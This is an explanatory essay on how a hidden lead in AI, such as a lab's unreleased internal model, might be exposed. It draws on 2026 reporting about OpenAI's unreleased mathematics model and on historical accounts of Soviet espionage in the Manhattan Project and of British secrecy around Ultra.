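# Espionage and insider leaks as the likely exposure of a covert AI lead

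## What a covert AI lead is and how it could be exposed

A **covert AI lead** is an advantage in artificial intelligence whose existence or size a company or state hides from rivals, the public or its own government. A company might hide its lead to keep competitors from rushing to catch up, while a state might do so to keep an adversary from copying the technology or preparing against it. The lead is exposed when someone it was hidden from learns of its existence or size.

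Hardware could expose such a lead, because advanced AI needs a great many specialised chips and large buildings to house them. The researchers, engineers and managers who build the system could also reveal it, because they are insiders, with legitimate access to all or part of the secret.

### Three secrets

A holder may want to hide that its programme exists, how capable its systems are, or how those systems work. An insider can reveal the programme's existence in a single remark. A remark can also reveal a capability if the listener believes it, for example that the new model does in an afternoon what used to take a research group a year. Revealing how the system works takes far more information, because it depends on code, data and a long series of engineering decisions that few people could recite. A thief can avoid that difficulty by copying the model weights, the very large set of numbers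 that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model, even without understanding how its makers arrived at it.

It is no secret that well-known companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic, the maker of Claude, train AI models. But outsiders do not know how good the best of those models are on a given day, because companies use them internally before releasing them. Internal deployment means using a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. The interval before release can be long. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

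Research on internal deployment has mostly treated it as an oversight problem, but the same facts describe the conditions for a covert lead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and AI research, and that policymakers and the public can see little of this work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use precedes everything the public later sees, so a company that uses its best model to speed up research is deciding privately which products will exist next and when. A company could therefore extend its lead without outsiders knowing.

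The holder may not know the size of its lead either. Companies publicly describe a model's capabilities when they release it or soon after, but according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether they test their internal models as systematically. A company also cannot easily tell how far ahead it is when its competitors have unreleased models too.

Many people in the field expect the practice to spread. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a compromise in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models trained to imitate it. Customers would then see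 a real product but learn little about the larger model behind it. The group of interviewees was small, but the company with the best-documented recent case has already moved partly in this direction.

### The unreleased mathematics model

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI itself revealed that it had a model well ahead of the ones it sold. It first did so on September 8 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presented a solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The company attributed the proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", a model already on sale. Training of the internal model had begun on August 28, so its existence had been secret for eleven days.

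On September 21, OpenAI announced that the model had resolved over 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training, as Rai reported in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (2026), but it did not say which ones. OpenAI released the results on October 6 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but gave no date, as The Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

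OpenAI treated the three secrets differently. Its programme was public from the start, and it revealed the new model's capability at times it chose. It kept secret how the model works, along with some smaller details. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's name nor the prompts behind the results.

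Outsiders could check only some of this. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step. Such a proof holds regardless of who or what wrote it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 after someone found a sign error in a proof. Even a correct proof does not reveal how much help the model had, which a rival trying to measure the lead would most want to know. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating such claims as unverified until the company released the model and others could repeat the results.

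On October 26 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Announcing a capability without the evidence may reveal a lead or exaggerate one, and competitors have to guess which.

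None of this was a covert AI lead, because OpenAI announced it. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and it could have published nothing. Companies have since discussed something close to that. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a November 24 report by the news site Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said their next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some might never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the labs. Neither company had announced such a decision, and OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only a week earlier, which Exame treats as distinct from the unreleased systems. The public learned of this gap because more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions spoke to Axios.

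### Secret from whom

The holder of a covert AI lead may hide it from a rival state, a rival company, its own government or the public. One of them can learn of the lead without the others knowing, so an account of its exposure is incomplete unless it says who found out.

Events before the mathematics model illustrate the point. According to the account summarised in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made a breakthrough on August 15 after almost a year of work on problems about fluids. On September 1 a rumour reached OpenAI that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI launched its own effort the same day. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit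 controversy* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." A group of about 10,000 AI agents had the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour had its effect even though it was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, not a Millennium Prize problem. Willison compares the case with computer security, where word that a flaw exists can now be enough for someone else to set AI agents looking for it, and asks whether the same has become true of mathematics. If it has, a rival can benefit from a disclosure without learning the method, provided it believes the result is possible and has the computers. The episode is limited evidence about guarded secrets, because the two men were preparing a publication and had nothing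 like a security regime. Still, word of their work had reached a competitor about a week before OpenAI's announcement made the matter public.

How the news had spread became part of a dispute. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had typed into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was published, but that it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If that happened, information passed from one company's employee to a competitor without anyone deciding to disclose it.

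Who learns of a covert AI lead depends largely on how it is exposed. Espionage is secret collection for a rival, either through an insider who was recruited or volunteered, or by technical means such as breaking into a computer network. The rival has good reason to keep quiet about what it learns, because if the lead's holder suspects nothing, the source will stay in place. The holder, the public and every other state may therefore go on believing that the secret is safe. A leak is a deliberate or careless disclosure by an insider to the press, the public or another unauthorised person. A leak that reaches a newspaper informs everyone, including foreign intelligence services. Because press leaks leave printed evidence immediately, while successful espionage may come to light decades later or never, a simple count of known cases will make spies look rarer than they were.

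Whistleblowing is a deliberate disclosure meant to report wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside official channels. An employee who goes to a regulator may inform only the government.

The holder's own government may not know about a covert lead, because companies don't generally tell officials how good their unreleased models are. Some governments have begun to ask for this kind of information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* refers to non-public reports on internal AI use that developers owe regulators under California's law SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Where those duties apply, a government could know of a lead that the public does not. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that some internal systems escape the obligations altogether because the line between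 "research", which the rules exempt, and "deployment", which they cover, is blurred.

### Working on a programme and being in the know

In a programme with five thousand employees, only some are in the know, meaning that they hold enough of the secret to expose it. An electrician who wires a data centre and the accountant who pays the electrician both work on the programme, but they may have no idea what the newest model can do. Security officers try to keep the number of people in the know small through compartmentation, by dividing the secret so that each person learns only what their job requires.

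How many people know depends on which secret the holder is trying to keep. Nearly everyone on the payroll, including electricians, may know that the programme exists. The number who know the whole method could be very small, because one team may know the data, another the training code, and only a few senior people how the parts fit together.

Compartmentation protects a method much better than it protects a capability, because anyone who uses a model can see what it does. An internal model gives its owner an advantage largely through use, so a company that wants its researchers to work faster with the model has to give them access to it. The company can restrict access to a trusted few, but it then gives up part of the benefit that made the lead worth hiding.

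### The claim to test

The claim is that people are more likely to expose a covert AI lead than machines, buildings or the visible use of AI. It covers insiders who spy for a rival, leak or blow the whistle. If a foreign service stole model weights over a network without inside help, that would be espionage, but it would count against the claim. The most likely source of exposure could also depend on who the secret is kept from, with people the main danger if it is the public and machines if it is a hostile state.

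Some researchers see insiders as an important means of exposing hidden AI capabilities. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named insiders who leak milestones as one of the pressures against keeping capabilities internal, along with commercial incentives to release and a culture of boasting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged whistleblower programmes and staff interviews likely to be effective, and noted that they can test many kinds of claims, including those about models, working practices and chip production. But they were writing about governments that had signed an agreement and accepted some checking, whereas the holder of a covert lead has accepted none. These opinions are a reason to take seriously the claim that espionage or leaks would probably expose a covert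 lead, but they don't settle it.

History provides firmer evidence, and the natural comparison is between two programmes of the Second World War. The Manhattan Project was the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, and Soviet spies inside it reported on the work as it happened. Ultra was the intelligence that British codebreakers and their allies obtained from enemy ciphers. Germany did not discover it during the war, and the British public learned of it only in the 1970s. Both programmes relied on thousands of people under strict wartime secrecy, so headcount alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

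A covert lead could also be exposed by means other than human sources. A rival might track the sale and shipment of AI chips, look for data centres and the electricity they draw, or break into the holder's computers. Inspectors might visit, if a treaty let them in. The holder might also give the lead away by using its systems to make products or discoveries that call for an explanation. For example, Exame reports that Alpöge has since presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, produced with the help of a research version of Claude. Finally, the holder may announce the lead itself, as OpenAI did eleven days after it started training.

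## How Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project

The United States Army took over the country's uranium research in 1942 and dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. In the three years between, it hid one of the largest industrial undertakings in American history from Germany, Japan and almost everyone in America. But the intelligence services of the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, had sources at several of the project's sites, including at least four in the laboratory that designed the bomb.

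### The workforce and the people in the know

The most reliable staffing figures come from a once-secret personnel report. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses it to reconstruct monthly employment, which peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* gives a figure of nearly 129,000 but cites no source for it.

Workers left so often that the project's contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, averaged 20% a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of the hires came before the end of the war, though he allows that the project may have hired some people more than once. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most.

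Most of these workers did not know what they were making. When Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing, he learned only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* explains that the leading physicists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, while construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges and learned what their jobs required. The personnel statistics count jobs, so they don't show how many people knew about the bomb, but it was a small fraction of the payroll.

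General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, called compartmentation "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army under Groves applied it well beyond the laboratories. The Army split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no single person saw much of the whole. It told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several firms. At one uranium plant, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of what the machines did.

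Many scientists thought compartmentation hindered the work too much. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to work on the chain reaction, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people who each held half of an answer could not talk to each other. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month partly because he found the policy depressing. Groves believed that compartmentation sped up the work by keeping people to their own tasks. There is no way to test whether he or Szilard was right.

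J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted his scientists to speak freely to one another. In return, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he conceded that the laboratory would need tight controls against outside leaks. Groves had planned to put the scientists in uniform, but he gave way when many of those Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly, where scientists discussed work on all parts of the bomb. Groves complained, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding technicians.

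The Army kept the town around this open laboratory tightly closed. Military police guarded the gates, and from December 1943 censors read the mail. These controls did less to prevent carelessness, and night patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. Groves's strongest protection was keeping scientists from knowing what the others were doing, but this largely fell away once a scientist had passed the gate.

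### From Britain to Moscow

Moscow's first warning came from Britain, where work on the bomb was ahead of America's in 1941. That year a source in the British government, usually identified as John Cairncross, reported that British scientists thought a uranium bomb was feasible. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov later inferred that there was a secret programme because Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had joined the British research, told a leader of the exiled German Communist Party that he had information Soviet intelligence might want.

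In America the first approaches were made through the Communist Party. In October 1942 a leading West Coast Communist advised a party member who worked at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work there. The employee and other sympathisers gave information to party members, who passed it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The FBI and Army investigators knew by February 1943 that information was leaking, and the National Counterintelligence Center credits them with promptly identifying the employees involved.

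A more professional operation followed at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists worked on the reactors that make plutonium. Arthur Adams, an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, contacted Clarence Hiskey, a scientist on the project. The FBI followed Adams closely and searched his New York apartment in 1944, but he escaped to the Soviet Union. Hiskey was never indicted for espionage, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

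Los Alamos was harder to reach. Its people could leave the area only in emergencies until the autumn of 1944, so a source there had to get leave or meet a courier in New Mexico. Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia, collected material from both Fuchs and David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts helped him and Gold get back in touch after they lost contact. Gold delivered the material to Soviet officers under official cover in New York, who sent the papers to Moscow and reported by enciphered cable. *Spies: The Rise and Fall of the KGB in America* (John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, 2009) puts the total from the project at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Historians commonly use the later name KGB for the wartime service that ran Fuchs and Greenglass alongside the GRU.

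### Four spies at Los Alamos

Fuchs had by far the best access. He came to America with the British team and, before going to Los Alamos, worked out the theory of the control system for a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Carr (2020) points out in *Oscar Seborer* that Fuchs, as a member of the scientific staff, could attend meetings across divisions, and that very few senior researchers knew as much as he did about both the weapon and the production of its fuel.

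Fuchs gave Gold sketches of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb, according to an archived history page titled *Spies*. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery from Los Alamos to June 1945. His spying in America probably began earlier, since a Soviet cable of April 10, 1945 already discusses information from him on separating uranium. His motive was political. As a student in Germany, he had joined the Communist Party because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to resist Hitler. He later accepted some money from the KGB and told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty. British and American investigators identified him in 1949. He confessed after several interviews, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years, of which he served nine, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

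Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. While on leave in New York in 1944, he sought out a Soviet representative and offered his services. Vassiliev's notes from the KGB's archive record Hall's explanation that the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Decades later Hall maintained that he had at first meant only to tell Moscow that the bomb existed, but according to the same notes he also wanted the Soviet Union to follow the progress of the experiments. He supplied data on implosion and uranium separation. Although neither he nor Fuchs knew that the other was a spy, the Department of Energy describes Hall's material as an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it.

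The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s. He admitted nothing under questioning, and the evidence against him came from decrypted Soviet cables that the government would not reveal in court, so officials quietly let the matter drop, according to the Department of Energy. The government did not release the cables to the public until 1995.

Greenglass was a machinist who had no scientific training and did not attend the colloquium. He made models of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that make an implosion even, and gave the Soviets a physical sample of part of the triggering mechanism. He was a committed communist whose brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, was already running a group of engineers who spied for Moscow. The FBI traced him through Gold in June 1950. He confessed, testified against his sister Ethel and her husband, and spent nearly a decade in prison. The Rosenbergs were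 executed in the electric chair.

Oscar Seborer was unknown to the public until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. He came from a New York family with many communist connections, and the Army assigned him to the project because he had studied electrical engineering. From December 1944 he worked as a technician in the group that developed the circuit for firing all the bomb's detonators at once. His go-between was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York.

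The FBI learned the story in 1955 from Jack Childs, a senior American Communist who had been informing on the party since 1952. Needleman had written down Seborer's name for Childs, added that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper. By then Seborer was living in the Soviet bloc. The FBI also held back from questioning people who knew Seborer, because Needleman might have guessed that the source was Childs, one of the bureau's most valuable informants.

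Accounts differ on how much Seborer gave away. Needleman's boast is hard to reconcile with a 1947 KGB message in which Moscow complained that Seborer's group had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have passed information to the GRU before the KGB took over the group, and note that the Soviet Union decorated him in 1964. The New York Times claimed in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three spies. Carr, a historian at the laboratory, reviewed the same documents and found no support for this claim. A technician in Seborer's job would have known a few electronic components well and almost nothing about plutonium production or weapons physics, and Carr rates his access as about as valuable as Greenglass's.

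### Spies at other sites

George Koval was an infiltrator, born in Iowa, who had moved to the Soviet Union with his family and was trained by the GRU before he returned to America. The Army then drafted him and assigned him to Oak Ridge, where his job monitoring radiation took him through much of the site. He later worked in Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bomb's trigger. The FBI found notes on Oak Ridge experiments in Adams's apartment, and Klehr and Haynes think they could have come from Koval, though Seborer had also worked at Oak Ridge. Koval went back to the Soviet Union in 1948. He became widely known in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death, and what he passed is known mostly from Russian accounts.

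Alan Nunn May, a British physicist with communist sympathies, worked on the Canadian side of the programme. In 1945 he gave the GRU information about the reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, and tiny samples of uranium. He said he had acted for the safety of mankind. Canadian and British authorities identified him within months, sooner than any of the Los Alamos spies, and a British court sent him to prison in 1946.

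Soviet intelligence had other sources as well. Russell McNutt, an engineer, supplied plans for the Oak Ridge plant, and historians have still not identified a source who provided data on plutonium.

### Why security failed

Groves's officers put much of their effort into keeping the project secret from Germany and out of the newspapers. After the war, Groves told Congress that they had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions and had not tried to root out disloyalty. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) adds that this was partly because Groves worried that Congress would discover how much the project cost and cut it off, or investigate its leaders afterwards. A system built to prevent that would not necessarily detect a physicist who never gossiped and spoke only to his courier.

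Most of the known spies believed in the Soviet cause, which made them hard to find because investigators had few debts or unexplained purchases to discover. Communist associations were a poor guide, since a great many talented scientists had them and only a few of those scientists spied. Groves did not think he could do without the rest. In June 1943 Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Pash listed replacing him as one option, but recommended that Groves and the Army's intelligence chief warn him in person, and suggested giving him bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered his clearance the next month. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he later explained. He seems to have judged Oppenheimer correctly, but a rule that weighed doubts against usefulness would always favour the most gifted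 people, who could also reveal the most.

Fuchs did not have to pass an American check because Groves relied on British assurances about the members of the British mission. The British had cleared Fuchs despite his communist past because they needed physicists too.

The Army and the FBI also split responsibility for catching spies. Under an agreement revised in February 1942, the Army's intelligence division watched soldiers, War Department employees and much of the munitions industry, while the FBI handled most other suspects. The Army was therefore responsible for investigating a machinist at Los Alamos but not his courier, who fell to the FBI, and the two agencies had poor relations. The Army complicated matters at the end of 1943 by transferring domestic counterintelligence to another office. Groves responded by moving the officers who worked on his project into his own organisation.

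When investigators did find a suspect, they usually removed him quietly. The Berkeley laboratory dismissed suspected employees, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. The Army sent a reserve officer dismissed from the Chicago laboratory to northern Canada, then discovered that he had taken highly classified papers with him. Security officers had the papers seized from his baggage and arranged his transfer to the Pacific. This approach avoided public trials that might have revealed the project to Germany. It also meant that nobody at Los Alamos saw a colleague imprisoned for atomic espionage during the war.

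### What the spying was worth

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb. A plutonium bomb suited the Soviets because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Enriching enough uranium from poor ore for a simpler bomb would have been slow and expensive, but poor ore was adequate for making plutonium. A plutonium bomb requires implosion, the most difficult part of the American design, and Fuchs and Hall had each described it. Because their descriptions agreed, Moscow could also be more confident that the FBI had not planted a design that would fail.

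In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet programme, David Holloway concluded that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that espionage saved them two or three years. He based this estimate on his judgement of the scientists' abilities, not a calculation. He also thought the intelligence would have helped more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

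Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubted that the spying saved any time. Soviet scientists did not trust the material and laboriously checked it, repeating much of the Americans' work. Even so, he accepted that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Holloway's estimate seems more likely, since checking a design is generally easier than inventing one. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet bomb scientists, evidently thought the help was real. After the Cold War he wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs, and suggested a medal.

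Soviet engineers also learned from the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of how it had made the bomb. The government published it on August 11, 1945, five days after Hiroshima. The report left out the most sensitive details, but the engineers used it as a guide to separating isotopes and as a list of problems they would have to solve. Any estimate of the time that espionage saved therefore has to separate what the spies supplied from what the American government published, and neither historian could do so precisely.

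Saving two years could still matter a good deal. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, partly because he expected the bomb to deter the Americans.

Even with the stolen papers, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and plants. Wellerstein cites estimates that its programme used about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American one. A thief who copied model weights would need only enough computers to run the model, so the theft could save much more time than it did for the Soviet Union.

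### How long it took Washington to find out

American officials knew from 1943 that Soviet agents were after the bomb, but not that the agents had succeeded at Los Alamos. The project's secret history claimed that quick action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found this claim on a page declassified only that year, and dates the history to 1944. Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reproduces a New York Times article that dates the Army's secret report on security to December 1945. If the later date is right for that page, the Army still believed it had protected the secret three months after strong evidence to the contrary had emerged in Canada.

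That evidence came from Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, who defected in September 1945. The documents he brought with him led to May and showed that Soviet intelligence had reached the atomic programme. The National Counterintelligence Center says that project agents learned of the espionage at Los Alamos in the late summer of 1945, but that knowledge did not lead them to any of the four spies.

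Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had worked for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI later that year, and the KGB responded by recalling officers and shutting down many of its networks. By 1947 it was short of atomic sources because its people had changed jobs after the war, not because they had been caught. Hall had gone to graduate school, Greenglass was running a machine shop with Rosenberg, and Seborer was about to start at the University of Michigan.

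The United States began to identify the Los Alamos spies by decoding Soviet cables. Its codebreakers had copies of thousands of cables from the 1940s, and under a secret programme called Venona they slowly learned to read some of them. In 1948, the codebreaker Meredith Gardner asked the FBI for commercial messages that the Soviets had sent in 1944. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, these messages helped him make major progress, and Venona then uncovered a report by Fuchs on the bomb project.

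British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, and within six months the FBI had arrested Gold, Greenglass and Rosenberg. All of these arrests came after the Soviet test. The US government withheld some of its findings from the public to keep Venona secret. The Soviet government knew what its spies had delivered and the US government knew part of it, but the American public did not learn about Hall until 1995 or about Seborer until 2019.

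### Germany, Japan and the American public

Project leaders had expected Germany to mount an espionage campaign as vigorous as the Soviet one, but they found no sign of it beyond what a committee in 1944 called "suspicious indications". This is weak evidence that there was no such campaign, because the project's officers also missed four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Stronger evidence comes from ten captured German physicists whom the British interned in a country house with hidden microphones. The recordings show that the news of Hiroshima astonished them.

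Groves applied his rules to Congress as well. The Army paid for the project out of its general funds until early 1944, when the project had grown too expensive to hide there. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, then briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and four senators in June. They agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues. Harry Truman was not among them, and Stalin is said to have known about the project long before Truman did, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

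Careless talk was still common. According to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), a Federation of American Scientists summary of the declassified project history, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which classified information had reached unauthorised people, compared with about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. Several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed their congregations with sermons on the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

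The press came closer to exposing the project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Compliance was voluntary, and they mostly complied. But late that year a Washington Post columnist wrote that a Senate committee chaired by Truman was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Several Tennessee newspapers quoted a general who said that the Clinton Engineer Works, the official name of the Oak Ridge site, was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. Readers could have learned from them that a large project was under way, but not what the weapon was. Most Americans, including most of the people who had worked on the bomb, learned of it on August 6, 1945, when Truman announced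 that the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

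## How Ultra was kept secret, and from whom

When Truman announced the atomic bomb in August 1945, the British government was guarding another secret that thousands of people shared, and it kept guarding it for 29 more years. The secret was Ultra, the intelligence from deciphered enemy messages. Most of the work took place at Bletchley Park, a country estate north-west of London. Ultra is weaker evidence than it first appears that a very large group can keep quiet, because Soviet intelligence had an agent inside Bletchley by 1942 and Germany received several warnings that it failed to understand.

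Much of Ultra came from messages enciphered on Enigma, a portable machine that German forces used for radio traffic. Its rotating wheels and plugboard turned each letter into another, and the substitution changed with every keystroke. Sender and receiver had to set up their machines identically, following a key that usually changed every day. To find the key, the codebreakers guessed a phrase, known as a crib, that a message probably contained, and used electromechanical machines called Bombes to test it against possible settings. They also read Tunny, a more complex cipher that the German high command used on its teleprinter links.

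These methods were fragile. Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, quotes a 1944 warning from the mathematician Gordon Welchman that "small improvements in the enemy's machines and methods could and may yet defeat us". This made Ultra harder to protect than the bomb. If Germany had discovered the Manhattan Project, the Americans could still have finished it, but if Germany had become certain that the Allies were reading its ciphers, it could have changed them and cut off the intelligence.

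### The people who worked on it

The Government Code and Cypher School, the agency that ran Bletchley, had 130 staff in 1939, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). It had just under 3,800 by the end of March 1943 and 8,955 in January 1945, of whom 5,599 came from the armed services. The Open University puts the eventual total at more than 10,000, including staff at the other sites Bletchley controlled. Much of the growth came from staffing the machines. Each Bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, and by 1945 the agency had about 200 Bombes. Most operators were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service.

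Bletchley also depended on people it did not employ. The Y Service, the network of stations that listened for enemy radio traffic, had about 10,000 staff. Another 13,000 people worked at the two main American codebreaking centres, many of them on Japanese codes. The American figure comes from Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study of German suspicions about Enigma that the US National Security Agency (NSA) declassified in 2007.

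Nobody seems to have counted how many of these people understood that the Allies were reading Enigma. A radio operator in the Y Service took down meaningless groups of letters and did not need to know whether anyone could read them. A Wren tending a Bombe could presumably tell that she was helping to break a cipher, but she did not see the decrypted messages. Decoders and translators saw them. In Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*, Rozanne Colchester recalls decoding a message one night and finding that Italian bombers would leave Tripoli in two and a half hours.

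Meyer estimates that thousands of people in Britain, America and the war theatres knew that the Allies were reading high-level German signals. He thinks only a handful knew which ciphers the Allies had broken, how they had done it and how quickly the results arrived.

### How Bletchley protected the secret

Bletchley divided the work between separate buildings. Hut 6 deciphered the Enigma messages of the German army and air force, and Hut 3 translated them and judged what they meant. Hut 3 staff could not enter Hut 6. Recruits swore never to discuss their work and signed the Official Secrets Act, which made unauthorised disclosure a crime. Managers repeatedly warned them about careless talk and what would happen to offenders.

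The government hid the money as well. In 1941 it recorded £18,429 in salaries for technical staff on loan from the Post Office as "free services rendered" in an appendix to the Post Office's accounts. Larger sums reached Bletchley through the secret budget of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

The intelligence was useless unless it reached commanders, but each new recipient was another person who might talk. In April 1940 as few as 30 officers outside Bletchley and MI6 knew where it came from. Bletchley gave other readers a cover story by rewriting deciphered messages to look like reports from human agents. It attributed some of the best to "Boniface", an invented spy at the highest levels of the German state. The cover story also meant that a German who came across a British report would start looking for a traitor instead of examining the cipher.

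The MI6 officer Frederick Winterbotham set up Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to each field headquarters that received Ultra. Each unit had its own cipher link, showed the messages only to the few officers on an approved list, and made sure no copies stayed behind. To reach the most senior army commanders, the British enciphered Ultra with one-time pads, sheets of random characters that are used only once. An enemy cannot break this cipher if the users follow the rules. For lower headquarters, the British used Typex, a machine of their own that resembled Enigma. Breaking Typex would have let the Germans read some of Ultra. They had captured Typex machines without their rotors at Dunkirk, but after the war their codebreakers explained their lack of progress by saying that Enigma was unbreakable.

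The most important rule was that commanders could not act on Ultra unless the enemy could attribute the action to some other source. Before attacking a supply ship or submarine located through Ultra, the Allies usually sent an aircraft to be seen flying over it. Because of this rule, they lost time and some targets.

Allied forces did not always follow the rule. In August 1943 the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at one submarine rendezvous after another. In March 1944 they sank the submarine UIT-22 and the tanker *Brake* at a rendezvous in the Indian Ocean without a convincing cover, and the German navy responded by giving each submarine its own cipher settings.

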